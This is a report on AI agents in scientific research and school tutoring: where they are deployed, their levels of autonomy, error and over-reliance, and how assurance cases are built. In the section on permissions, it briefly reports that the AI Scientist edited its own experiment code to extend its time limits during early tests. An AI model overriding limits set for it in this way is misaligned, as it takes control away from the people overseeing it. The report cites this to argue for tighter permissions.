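# AI Agents in Scientific Research and Education: Where They Are Used and How to Assure Their Safety

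## What research agents, tutoring agents and safety assurance are

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its actions as it goes and using tools such as web search, program code or laboratory equipment. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. A research agent carries out one or more stages of scientific work, such as searching the literature, proposing hypotheses, analysing data or operating robots. A tutoring agent teaches a student interactively, choosing which explanation, question or exercise to give next. Safety assurance means producing and checking evidence that such a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

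Anyone who approves an agent for a laboratory or a classroom has to find out whether the agent is right and whether the people around it can still tell when it is wrong.

### Agents, chatbots and pipelines

The word "agent" has no settled definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and still find it in the leading companies' own documents. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centers on language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Unlike OpenAI's definition, which focuses on the result, Anthropic's focuses on who chooses the steps. That matters more to someone approving an agent, because it determines how much anyone can test in advance.

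Suppose a scientist wants to find every published trial of a certain drug and extract the doses. A chatbot that answers once would produce a list for the scientist to read. A fixed pipeline would run a search, a filter and an extraction in an order set by a programmer, perhaps with an LLM working at each stage. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this a workflow and reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model chooses what happens next. An agent given the same job would decide its steps as it worked, rather than follow a sequence written beforehand. It might search, find half the papers behind a paywall, look for free versions, write a script to read the dose tables, and then search again with a new term.

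Agents are harder to check than chatbots or pipelines. A chatbot's reader has one output to judge, and a pipeline's owner has a finite list of stages to test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that no one can list all of an agent's possible action sequences before deployment, and that its intermediate steps accumulate faster than a person can review them. An early mistake also affects every later step. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) single out the ability to act directly on other systems as what separates agents from earlier generative AI.

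*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if the system, rather than a human, chooses the next action within at least one stage of research. This excludes systems that a person prompts through every step. The idea is older than LLMs. Two decades ago, the "Robot Scientist" project used a machine to form hypotheses about yeast genes, run the experiments and interpret the results. Its successors are self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments, robots run them and the results guide the next choice.

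Tutoring agents are more like chatbots, and many have few or no tools. They still count as agents because they repeatedly choose what to do next over a long exchange, and each choice affects a student.

Vendors' brochures also use the term "agentic AI". It is often just a synonym for "AI agents", but *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses it for several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work for long periods with little supervision.

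### Four steps of autonomy

An agent's level of autonomy is the number of decisions it makes before a person must approve or can intervene. Engineers have long graded machines this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and the levels of driving automation follow the same idea. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

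An approval decision needs less detail than that. Four steps are enough, and they differ in what a person can see before something happens.

| Step | What the person does | Research example | Tutoring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Asks, reads, does everything else | A biologist asks for a summary of a paper | A student asks why multiplying by a negative number flips an inequality |
| Proposes | Chooses among suggestions and carries them out | The agent drafts ten hypotheses with an experiment for each; the biologist picks one and runs it | The agent suggests next week's exercises for each pupil; the teacher sets them or does not |
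| Acts with approval | Signs off before any step with consequences | The agent writes instructions for a laboratory robot and waits for the chemist | The agent drafts each message to the student; a human tutor sends, edits or replaces it |
| Acts and reports later | Reads the record afterwards; can stop the agent | A self-driving laboratory works through the weekend and delivers results on Monday | The agent tutors a student at home all evening; the teacher sees a summary the next day |

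A system at the "answers" step is barely an agent. It belongs on the scale because people often use agents this way, and because it is the baseline for judging the benefit of extra autonomy.

The tutoring example for "acts with approval" is a real deployment. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the use of LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching, in maths chats at five UK secondary schools, where 17 human tutors reviewed every message before a student saw it. They approved 76.4% of the drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters. This suggests the drafts were good, but it also makes the review step fragile, since a tutor who has passed three out of four messages almost unchanged has less and less reason to read the next one closely. Most of the tutors named supporting several students at once as the system's most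 useful feature, which divides their attention further. Feng and colleagues call the end point "meaningless rubber stamping", and by then "acts with approval" has in practice become "acts and reports later".

Autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the model is. Feng and colleagues describe one agent, with the same model and tools, at each of their five levels of autonomy. An approver therefore cannot infer the level at which an agent will run from the model its supplier uses.

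An agent's step on the autonomy scale does not show how much it can access. An agent that can only call a calculator may run unsupervised for weeks and do very little harm, while one that asks before every action may have access to the email server and the chemical store. An approver therefore needs a written record of both the agent's step and its tools.

### Error and over-reliance

In research, an error means a wrong finding. Ding and colleagues list flaws that can make an agent's manuscript misleading: a weak baseline, a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or a result picked afterwards from many attempts. A well-written paper can contain all of these flaws.

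In teaching, an error is a wrong explanation or a wrong judgment of the student's work. *EduWild* (2026), which catalogues the failures of chatbots that teachers set up for their own classes, illustrates two kinds of wrong judgment. A chatbot may congratulate a student who writes 7 × 8 = 54, or reject a valid alternative proof because it doesn't match the model answer.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of automated feedback on statistics exams, found both obvious and subtle errors. On a question about cat and dog ownership, the model invented birds and fish, which is easy to spot and mostly harmless. Other feedback treated two correlation measures, Pearson's and Spearman's, as equals and omitted that Spearman's is valid for ranked categories. A student would have no reason to question that feedback. The study reasonably assumes, but did not measure, that subtle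 errors like this do the most lasting damage.

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output or help when one should have checked it, refused it or done the work oneself. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. By this definition, a programmer who distrusts a coding assistant but pastes in its insecure code to save time has still over-relied on it, which a questionnaire about trust will not detect.

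People can also rely too little on a system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Appropriate reliance is hard to measure when a system is nearly always right, because people who accept all its advice score very well even though they have stopped judging whether it is correct.

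Agents can also do slower damage through cognitive offloading, which means handing to a tool the thinking that a task would otherwise require. Offloading can be harmless, as with calculators. They have made people somewhat slower at mental arithmetic, but few mind, because calculators are reliable and the lost skill is narrow. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that LLMs are less dependable than calculators across the range of things people ask of them, and that the skills at stake, such as critical reasoning, are the ones people need to catch the LLMs' mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues add that skilled people lose such abilities through disuse, while learners may never develop them.

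The two risks multiply. If an agent errs at rate *e* and its users catch a share *d* of the errors, then errors get through at rate *e* × (1 − *d*). In a hypothetical case, an agent gets 4% of its answers wrong and users catch half of those errors, so 2% of its answers are wrong and uncaught. A more accurate agent gets only 2.5% wrong, but its answers are so polished that users catch just 15% of the errors, and about 2.1% of its answers are wrong and uncaught. An approver who looked only at *e* would consider the second agent an improvement.

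### Why a student is worse placed than a scientist

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and planted factual errors in its answers. The 177 participants could use an online textbook and a search engine, and could report problems with a button under every reply, for a small cash bonus. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), from the press office of Li's university, a learner had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Participants who met errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, against 60–66% for those who met none. Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it, so the true rate of noticing was probably somewhat higher than 15%, but the much lower practice scores suggest it was not much higher.

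Some participants checked a reply only when it conflicted with something they already knew, which happens less often for beginners because they know little about the subject. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) makes the same point about students who are already confused, and those are the students who ask for help. By contrast, a scientist reading an agent's analysis in a familiar field knows roughly how large the effect should be, can rerun the code, and has colleagues to ask.

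Other results look more encouraging. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions from the OpenAI model GPT-5.1, two of them wrong. The students rejected the wrong ones 92% of the time and the correct ones 21% of the time. But they had taken the subject or were taking it, and they were asked explicitly whether each solution was correct. A beginner alone with a chatbot has neither advantage. *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong* reports that most of 77 primary pupils could tell a robot's right answers from its wrong ones, and that whether pupils could do the sums themselves made a significant difference. So the studies conflict less than they seem to. Students detect errors better when they know the subject, and it probably helps to know that they are supposed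 to be judging the answers.

Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on agents too, especially when working slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Scientists will often be in that position when they use a research agent that draws on several fields at once.

Research and tutoring agents also differ in purpose. A scientist wants a result, so a research agent has done its job if its analysis is correct. A student solves an equation in order to learn, and a tutoring agent can supply the solution without teaching the student. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) reports several studies in which students with general-purpose chatbots produced better work than their peers but lost that advantage, or fell behind, in exams without the tool. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) gives the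 usual explanation, which is that students ask for the answer and skip the struggle that learning requires. Even a tutoring agent that never makes a mistake can fail in this way. Evidence of learning therefore has to come from an unaided test, which the student takes without the AI system.

### What an assurance case contains

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. The developer, the organisation that deploys the system or an outside firm can do this. A conformity assessment is narrower and involves a qualified body checking that a product meets stated requirements.

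Safety engineers usually set out their reasoning in an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim to its evidence and states its assumptions. They call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety; *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists security and reliability cases as other types. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

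"The model is safe" is not a claim that anyone can assess. Safe for whom, and doing what? A tutor that suits a revision class may be a bad choice for a child who is meeting fractions for the first time, and the sentence covers both. Compare "this tutor is acceptable for 14-year-olds revising algebra under a teacher". Now there is something to check, and the parts of a case fall out of it:

- Stated use: 14-year-olds who have already studied the topic, revising algebra, in a lesson with a teacher present.
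- Claim: the tutor is acceptable for that use, where "acceptable" stands for figures fixed beforehand, such as a ceiling on wrong explanations and unaided test scores no lower than those of classes without the tutor.
- Evidence: marked samples of the tutor's algebra replies, unaided test results, a record of the mistakes that teachers caught.
- Argument: the reasons why this evidence supports the claim, for instance that the samples cover the whole syllabus and include replies to students who were wrong.
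- Assumptions: whatever must stay true for the argument to hold. The teacher has time to look at the exchanges. The supplier has not swapped the underlying model.

People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for placing evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without explaining how the evidence supports it. If a tutoring agent is tested on five hundred well-formed algebra questions, someone has to explain why the results indicate how it will respond to a pupil who types half a question and a sad face.

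Every word of the stated use matters, perhaps "revising" most of all. Li suggests keeping chatbots away from students who are first learning a concept and bringing them in later, when the class knows the basics and is preparing for a test. A school that approved the tutor for revision and then used it to introduce quadratic equations would have no case for the new use.

Much of the evidence about a research agent comes from a provenance record, a log that links each claim to the data, code, sources and decisions that produced it. Some laboratories may also use an audit agent, a second AI system that checks the first one's records and claims. An audit agent can be wrong, so its conclusions need supporting evidence too.

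Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", engineers' term for a safety case used only to rubber-stamp a decision. They recommend starting the case when development begins and maintaining it until the system is retired. A school or laboratory that buys a finished product has to ask the supplier for the case made during development, but maintaining it after that is entirely up to the buyer.

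### The order of the work

Assurance tasks are done in order because each one informs the next. The first is to describe the deployment, including who will use the agent, for what purpose, with which tools and at what level of autonomy. Evaluators need this description to know which errors to look for. They then check for those errors, and afterwards measure over-reliance among the people who will use the agent, whether those are reviewers in a laboratory or students sitting an unaided test.

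How tightly to limit the agent depends on what neither the checks nor the people catch. Casper and Mindermann set out ten principles for managing agents, including giving an agent no more access than its task needs and keeping it interruptible. They acknowledge that the maturity of the evidence varies considerably across the ten. Outside standards and certificates come next, because the approver needs a written description of the agent's use to tell whether a certificate covers it. The approver then assembles the case and reopens it whenever the model, the tools or the users change.

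## What research agents are used for and how much they decide

A description of how a research agent is deployed starts with the stage of research it works on, because the stage largely determines what people can check. Agents now work at every stage, from searching the literature to writing the paper. Some are in everyday use, while others have been used only in the laboratory that built them.

### Which stages agents have reached

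Literature search is the most established use. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), researchers now have agents sift papers, query databases and curate data, and get results in minutes rather than hours or days. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) adds data analysis and programming to the tasks that scientists can already delegate. Much of this probably happens in general-purpose products. R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic deployed Claude Enterprise to more than 30,000 employees of the drug company BMS. An approver may therefore find staff doing research with agents that were not bought for that purpose.

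*Eye on AI*, from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), describes Biomni, a specialised Stanford agent with dozens of built-in biomedical tools. Its creators warn that it may give foundational papers too little weight. Scientists still decide what to search for, and someone has to notice when an important paper is missing.

Agents that propose hypotheses are newer and have fewer users. *AI for Biologists* (2026) lists Google's Co-Scientist, FutureHouse's Robin and the Virtual Lab, in which agents playing a principal investigator and several specialists designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. People supply the problem in all three systems. Co-Scientist has the clearest record of outside use. Google's *Gemini for Science* names the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories as users of a private preview.

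Designing an experiment that will work is harder than suggesting one. A protein that looks perfect on screen may not fold. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, report that 60% to more than 80% of the top-ranked computer designs for new protein binders typically fail in the lab.

Computation suits agents better, because a program can often score the result at once. Google's AlphaEvolve takes a problem written as code and a way to score answers. It then generates many candidate programs, keeps the best and makes new ones from them, all without supervision. It has helped design Google's chips and improved the analysis of genomics data. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* describes another system, Empirical Research Assistance, which writes research software and has forecast hospital admissions for respiratory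 illness. People define the score, which is a large part of the job. If a catalyst scores well in AlphaEvolve, a chemist still has to make and measure it to find out whether it works.

Agents that run physical experiments are mostly prototypes, though a few laboratories use them routinely. Agents are in everyday use for analysis that consists of writing and running code, but they are less dependable when the analysis requires knowing what the data should look like. Scientists already use agents to draft grant proposals, and at least one system writes entire papers. Lotz and Wenzel hold that humans remain the responsible authors no matter what they delegate.

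### Co-Scientist and the leukaemia drugs

Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on Google's Gemini model. A scientist types in a research goal, and a supervisor agent splits it into tasks. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes what happens next:

1. A generation agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, and a proximity agent clusters them so that the search doesn't keep returning to one idea.
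2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
3. A ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs and simulated debates decide the winner. Each gains or loses points under the Elo system, which chess uses to rate players.
4. An evolution agent refines and combines the leaders, which go back into the tournament.
5. A meta-review agent writes up the outcome as a proposal for the scientist.

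The system can search the web and query the databases ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) and UniProt (proteins). It spends most of its computing time checking hypotheses. But Gemini writes, reviews and judges the hypotheses, so a high rank mainly means that the same kind of model that wrote a hypothesis also rated it highly.

Google's team asked Co-Scientist for approved drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that the team gave the thirty top-ranked candidates to expert oncologists, who favoured drugs that act on several disease pathways. They chose five: binimetinib, pacritinib, cerivastatin, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate. According to AACR, three of the five showed activity against the leukaemia in laboratory tests.

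Three out of five is a good result, but it reflects the oncologists' judgment as well as the agent's, because they chose the five drugs from its 30 suggestions. Nobody knows how the other 25 would have done, or how well five drugs chosen by the same oncologists without the agent would have worked. Some of the five were also not unlikely candidates, since binimetinib already treats melanoma and pacritinib treats a cancer of the bone marrow. Many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish later fail in patients.

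Gary Peltz at Stanford came closer to a fair comparison when looking for drugs to treat liver fibrosis, or scarring. Peltz used long experience to pick two candidates, and Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of Peltz's candidates worked in human liver cells, but *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of Co-Scientist's three drug types did. Five candidates and one expert are too few to show that the agent chooses better, but the results suggest that its ideas are worth testing.

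In a third case, José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species. Before the group published, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, which returned five explanations within two days and ranked the group's own answer first. Google confirmed that the system had not seen the unpublished work. This case is still harder to interpret than the first two, because Penadés already knew the answer, and knowing which question to ask may have been much of the work.

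On the four-step scale of autonomy, Co-Scientist is at "proposes". Google states that users are responsible for any decision they make with its output.

### Robin and the return of the data

Robin goes one stage further by also analysing the results. FutureHouse, the AI startup that built it, tested it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. According to AACR, Robin began with a general query about what causes the disease, then narrowed this to a mechanism, phagocytosis, by which cells engulf and clear debris. It proposed experiments on drugs that might increase phagocytosis. Experts judged which proposals were feasible, and people tested a drug in cells. The drug increased phagocytosis, as Robin had predicted. Finch, the agent within Robin that analyses data, is designed to feed such results into the next hypothesis.

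FutureHouse estimates that Robin cut the time to reach an experiment-ready idea from more than 300 hours to under two. That estimate covers only the reading and thinking before an experiment, and lab work such as growing cells takes as long as before. Robin can't yet write a protocol precise enough to execute, so a scientist has to fill in the gaps. Finch, which analyses the data, also needs very carefully worded instructions from an expert in the field to be accurate, so Robin is unsuitable as a substitute for such an expert.

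### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist can carry out every step of research, from idea to paper, because it works on machine learning, where the experiments are programs. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, released it in August 2024 with academic partners. People gave the first version a small working experiment as a starting template. The system proposed variations, searched the literature to see whether each was new, edited the code, ran it, plotted the results and wrote a paper. An automated reviewer then graded the paper. Each paper cost about $15.

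A second version in 2025 no longer needed the templates and explored many branches of experiments before settling on one. Sakana's team submitted three manuscripts the system had written to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the team withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conference does, and people had chosen which three manuscripts to submit.

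The system is at the "acts and reports later" level for everything between the topic and the finished manuscript. The first thing a person has to judge may be a finished paper, with all the choices behind it already made, whereas Co-Scientist's user sees a list of ideas before anything happens.

### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, the agent's choices have physical consequences. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, has run for about three years. Robots mix and bake powders to make new materials, instruments measure them, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. According to Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert. The student logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. People set the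 direction of the research and improve the machines.

The Chalmers system in Sweden, announced in September 2026, also chooses its questions. It is an updated version of Ross King's robot scientist Eve, and King's earlier robot, Adam, did the yeast-gene work of two decades ago. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, explains that the team supplied information about the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. The system then identifies promising questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the outcomes and revises its understanding. King says people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics. An assessor would have to ask who approves a run, loads the robot and repairs it, because the university's announcement doesn't cover these details.

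Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, posted on 16 October 2026, describes agents that design molecules, test them with laboratory robots and use the results in the next design. It reports that this loop found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. Google calls the system a research prototype, according to 张's (2026) article *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Researchers still review the molecular sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots.

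VERID, software built by Delley and colleagues, provides a second approval. It keeps a digital copy of the robot's workbench, including the volume of liquid in every well. Before the robot moves, VERID runs the agent's commands on the copy and rejects any that would, for example, crash a pipette or draw from an empty well.

Delley and colleagues tested this with food dye and water. In one episode, an agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough, and the simulator rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent switched to seven tips, and the new plan passed. But mixing left a film of dye inside those seven tips that the eighth didn't have, which distorted the measurements. The simulator missed this problem because it tracks volumes and shapes but doesn't model the film. The agent noticed the discrepancy, swapped which tip stayed dry,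 saw the error move to the other end of the row, and found the cause by itself.

The agent needed human help in another test. Each step of a dilution should have halved the concentration, but for most dyes it fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. The agent attributed this to poor mixing. A human operator saw in the side-view video that dye was settling at the bottom of the wells and that some tips were pressing against the well floor. After the fix, the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

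VERID let an agent resume after a communication failure without repeating finished work. But if someone loads the wrong bottle onto the bench, the digital copy will presumably be wrong too, and every later check will rely on that copy. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists sample mix-ups and contamination among the problems in biological experiments.

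Other groups are also connecting models to laboratory equipment. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which makes robotic laboratories, had a model design and revise biology experiments. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor for making thin materials. An approver who cleared Co-Scientist as a source of ideas should treat its connection to a reactor as a different deployment.

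### Assistant or autonomous scientist?

In mathematics, an agent can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can verify every step, so nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Zitnik acknowledges that laboratories have confirmed several AI findings, but calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

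In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that current systems work well as assistants in the natural sciences but have flaws that more computing power and better software around the model won't remove. They exempt mathematics from this argument.

Bisht and colleagues first point out that people choose the problem before the agent begins. Journals also rarely publish failed experiments or the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, so models can't learn from them. Bisht and colleagues think that training models to be agreeable to human raters then pushes the models' ideas towards consensus. Finally, they argue that agents are poor at revising their beliefs, citing an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The same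 evaluation found that the underlying model explained far more of the variation in success than the software around it.

To test the point about consensus, they asked twelve leading models for new hypotheses extending about a hundred published papers. On the materials-science papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Asking ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct ideas from 2.9 to only 3.6. So a laboratory that consults several agents gets much less independent advice than it might expect. The experiment is weaker evidence about why the hypotheses were similar. Those being compared all extended the same paper, which would make anyone's suggestions somewhat alike, and comparing models only with one another doesn't show whether scientists' hypotheses would have been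 more varied.

The argument fits the systems above very well on the choice of problem. People chose to study leukaemia, liver fibrosis, macular degeneration and bacterial DNA. Even the Chalmers system, which finds its own questions, does so within yeast biology and under priorities set by people.

Google's prototype can learn from experiments, so Bisht and colleagues go too far when they write that current agentic systems have "no mechanism" for letting physical results revise the models behind their predictions. In a search for molecules that bind the protein myoglobin, the system picked out what looked like a better candidate, but controls showed that the molecule didn't recognise the target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. In the dye tests, one agent working unsupervised got worse over four rounds but recorded what had gone wrong, and its successor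 used those notes to cut the error more than fivefold. These are narrow tasks with quick feedback, and with the diluted dyes an agent settled on the wrong explanation. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that agentic systems are inherently unable to learn from experiments.

The definition of a co-scientist is also broad. Bisht and colleagues apply the term if people keep even one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the experiment or interpreting the results. By that standard, a laboratory that runs all weekend on a question someone set on Friday is a co-scientist. The label may be fair, but it covers both the system named Co-Scientist, which produces a list of ideas, and a robot handling chemicals overnight, and the two need very different approvals. Present evidence supports approving research agents to work on a problem set in advance,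 with a named person judging the results. It doesn't support letting an agent choose the problem and certify its own answer, except where a computer can check the answer.

### What the assessor writes down

The deployment description should record five facts. The table fills them in for two invented deployments, modelled on the systems above.

| Fact | Drug ideas for a leukaemia group | Weekend runs on a yeast robot |
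|---|---|---|
| Stage | Hypotheses only | Design, experiment and analysis |
| Tools | Web search; databases of molecules and proteins | Pipetting robot, incubator, plate reader, analysis code |
| Permissions | Reads public databases; cannot see patient records or order compounds | Uses listed strains and reagents; cannot change the safety checks |
| Approval points | An oncologist picks from the ranked list before anyone buys a drug | A biologist approves the question and materials on Friday; software checks each protocol; people see results on Monday |
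| Cost of a wrong result | Several weeks of wasted tests | Lost materials, and a false finding that steers later runs |

The research stage an agent works in and the tools it uses are usually easy to establish, but its permissions take more care because a tool often allows more than its purpose needs. For example, the AI Scientist could edit the code that ran its experiments, and in early tests it extended its own time limits. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which a central interface checks the agent's authorisation and records each time the agent claims a device.

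An approval point needs a named person, a note of what that person sees, and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. At the A-Lab, the work waits. Product logs may not record these decisions. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* explains that a successful run produces one log entry, which includes who started it, when, and how long it took. If an oncologist then rejects 25 of 30 candidates, the laboratory has to record that choice and the reasons itself.

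The harm a wrong result does depends heavily on how long it goes unnoticed. A pipette that hits a trough stops the work within seconds. By contrast, the A-Lab's 2023 paper reported dozens of new materials, outside researchers questioned whether they were new, and the correction came about two years later. For each kind of error, the assessor should write down who would notice it and how many experiments, papers or patients it could affect before then.

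## Where tutoring agents are used and where schools have barred them

A laboratory usually decides which agents its staff may use. A school has less control, because its students can open a chatbot on a phone at home. The same model may explain fractions in a supervised lesson and then do a student's fractions homework that night. Any approval therefore has to specify the permitted uses as well as the product.

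### Five uses of AI in schoolwork

The simplest use is homework help from a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. The student types or photographs a question and gets an answer, usually with the working. The chatbot has no information about what the class has covered unless the student provides it, and it will normally write a whole essay on request. No teacher sees the exchange, so any supervision comes from a parent, or from a teacher who later questions unusually good homework.

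A study mode is a chatbot setting that typically adds instructions to ask questions, give hints and hold back the full solution. Students still use it alone and can usually switch it off, which is tempting when homework is due soon. A trial that required students to stay in study mode would therefore be weak evidence of how they would use it at home.

A curriculum tutor is one that a school or education ministry buys or builds to fit its lessons. Singapore's ministry has built several AI tools into its national online platform, the Student Learning Space. In The Straits Times' *Schools guide students to use AI purposefully for learning* (2026), the ministry says that younger children learn mainly from print, that AI is introduced gradually as they grow older, and that teachers may withhold it. A reader's reply in the same newspaper, *How will we know if AI safeguards in schools work?* (2026),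 lists the controls on the platform's Learning Assistant. Teachers have to activate it and can cap the number of interactions, and it prompts students to think instead of simply giving answers.

The reader calls these controls sensible but rightly objects that they "describe intentions rather than outcomes". An assessor can confirm in five minutes that the cap works and still not know whether anyone learned more because of it. Singapore's education minister, Desmond Lee, told parliament in February 2026 that the ministry had no local data on whether AI use erodes cognitive abilities and was studying AI's effect on learning.

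The fourth use is an assistant that advises a human tutor. The student talks to a person, while the AI drafts replies or suggests what to try next. The LearnLM trial in UK schools worked this way, with tutors reviewing each message. Human supervision is closest in this use, as long as tutors keep reading the drafts. The charity Action Tutoring (2026) planned to pilot the reverse arrangement in around eight secondary schools from autumn 2026. An AI tool would deliver the tutoring, and researchers would study how much human support pupils need alongside it. A brochure could call either arrangement "AI-supported tutoring", so the assessor should ask whether the tutor or the AI sends the messages that students read.

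The last use is completing assignments for students rather than tutoring them. A chatbot gives the student text to copy, but an agent that controls a web browser can open the course website under the student's login, read the task, answer the quiz and upload the essay. This may look like an ordinary session on the website. The student learns nothing, even if every answer is correct. Nobody at the school supervises the agent, and no product approval covers it, because the school never bought it. The school can control the assessment, for example by having students write in class or explain their work aloud.

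*Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), an opinion piece in the newspaper Schools Week, warns students that they risk trading a short-term grade for a longer-term gap. Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026) reports that Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator at England's exams watchdog Ofqual, told a conference of school leaders that "outsourcing" students' thinking to AI is an "assault" on human potential. Neither warning includes a figure for how much coursework agents now complete, and schools would struggle to produce one because students who use agents this way have reason to hide it.

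The National Education Union (NEU) found that 76% of teachers who responded to its survey used AI. Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* reports that 61% of those users made teaching resources with it, 41% planned lessons and 38% did administrative work. Few of these tasks involve a child talking to a chatbot, so a teacher who uses AI every day may never have supervised a pupil using one. Teachers are also much less keen on tutoring agents than on their own AI tools. Schools Week reports that only 14% of NEU members in English state schools supported the government's plan for AI tutoring, while 49% disagreed and 36% had no opinion.

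### England's tutoring programme

The plan those teachers were judging dates from January 2026. The Department for Education (DfE) wants AI tutoring tools for disadvantaged pupils in Years 9 and 10, aged 13 to 15. The government's April press release, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, lists the subjects as English, maths, science and modern foreign languages. The tools should adapt to each pupil, help those who get stuck, and show teachers where pupils are struggling. The government thinks they could benefit up to 450,000 pupils a year. Companies may not train AI models on pupils' work without parental permission.

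In June, the UK government awarded eight contracts to develop AI tutoring tools for schools, each worth £300,000, or £360,000 with tax. They went to Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything Education, Medly AI and Zero Gravity Tech. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) covers the UK firms among them. Within weeks, PA Consulting had replaced Google. *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the government declined to discuss the negotiations but said it would not offer one supplier better terms than the rest. Google did not respond to repeated questions.

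Membership in the government's "Pioneer" group does not mean that a product has been approved, though salespeople may soon mention it to schools. Find Tender's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the official procurement notice, states that the contracts pay for research and development and do not include supplying the tools, which the government would buy separately. The government is also developing national benchmarks for AI in education, but *AI Classroom Tutors*, a page from its AI unit, states that these are not yet intended to show schools whether a tool is suitable.

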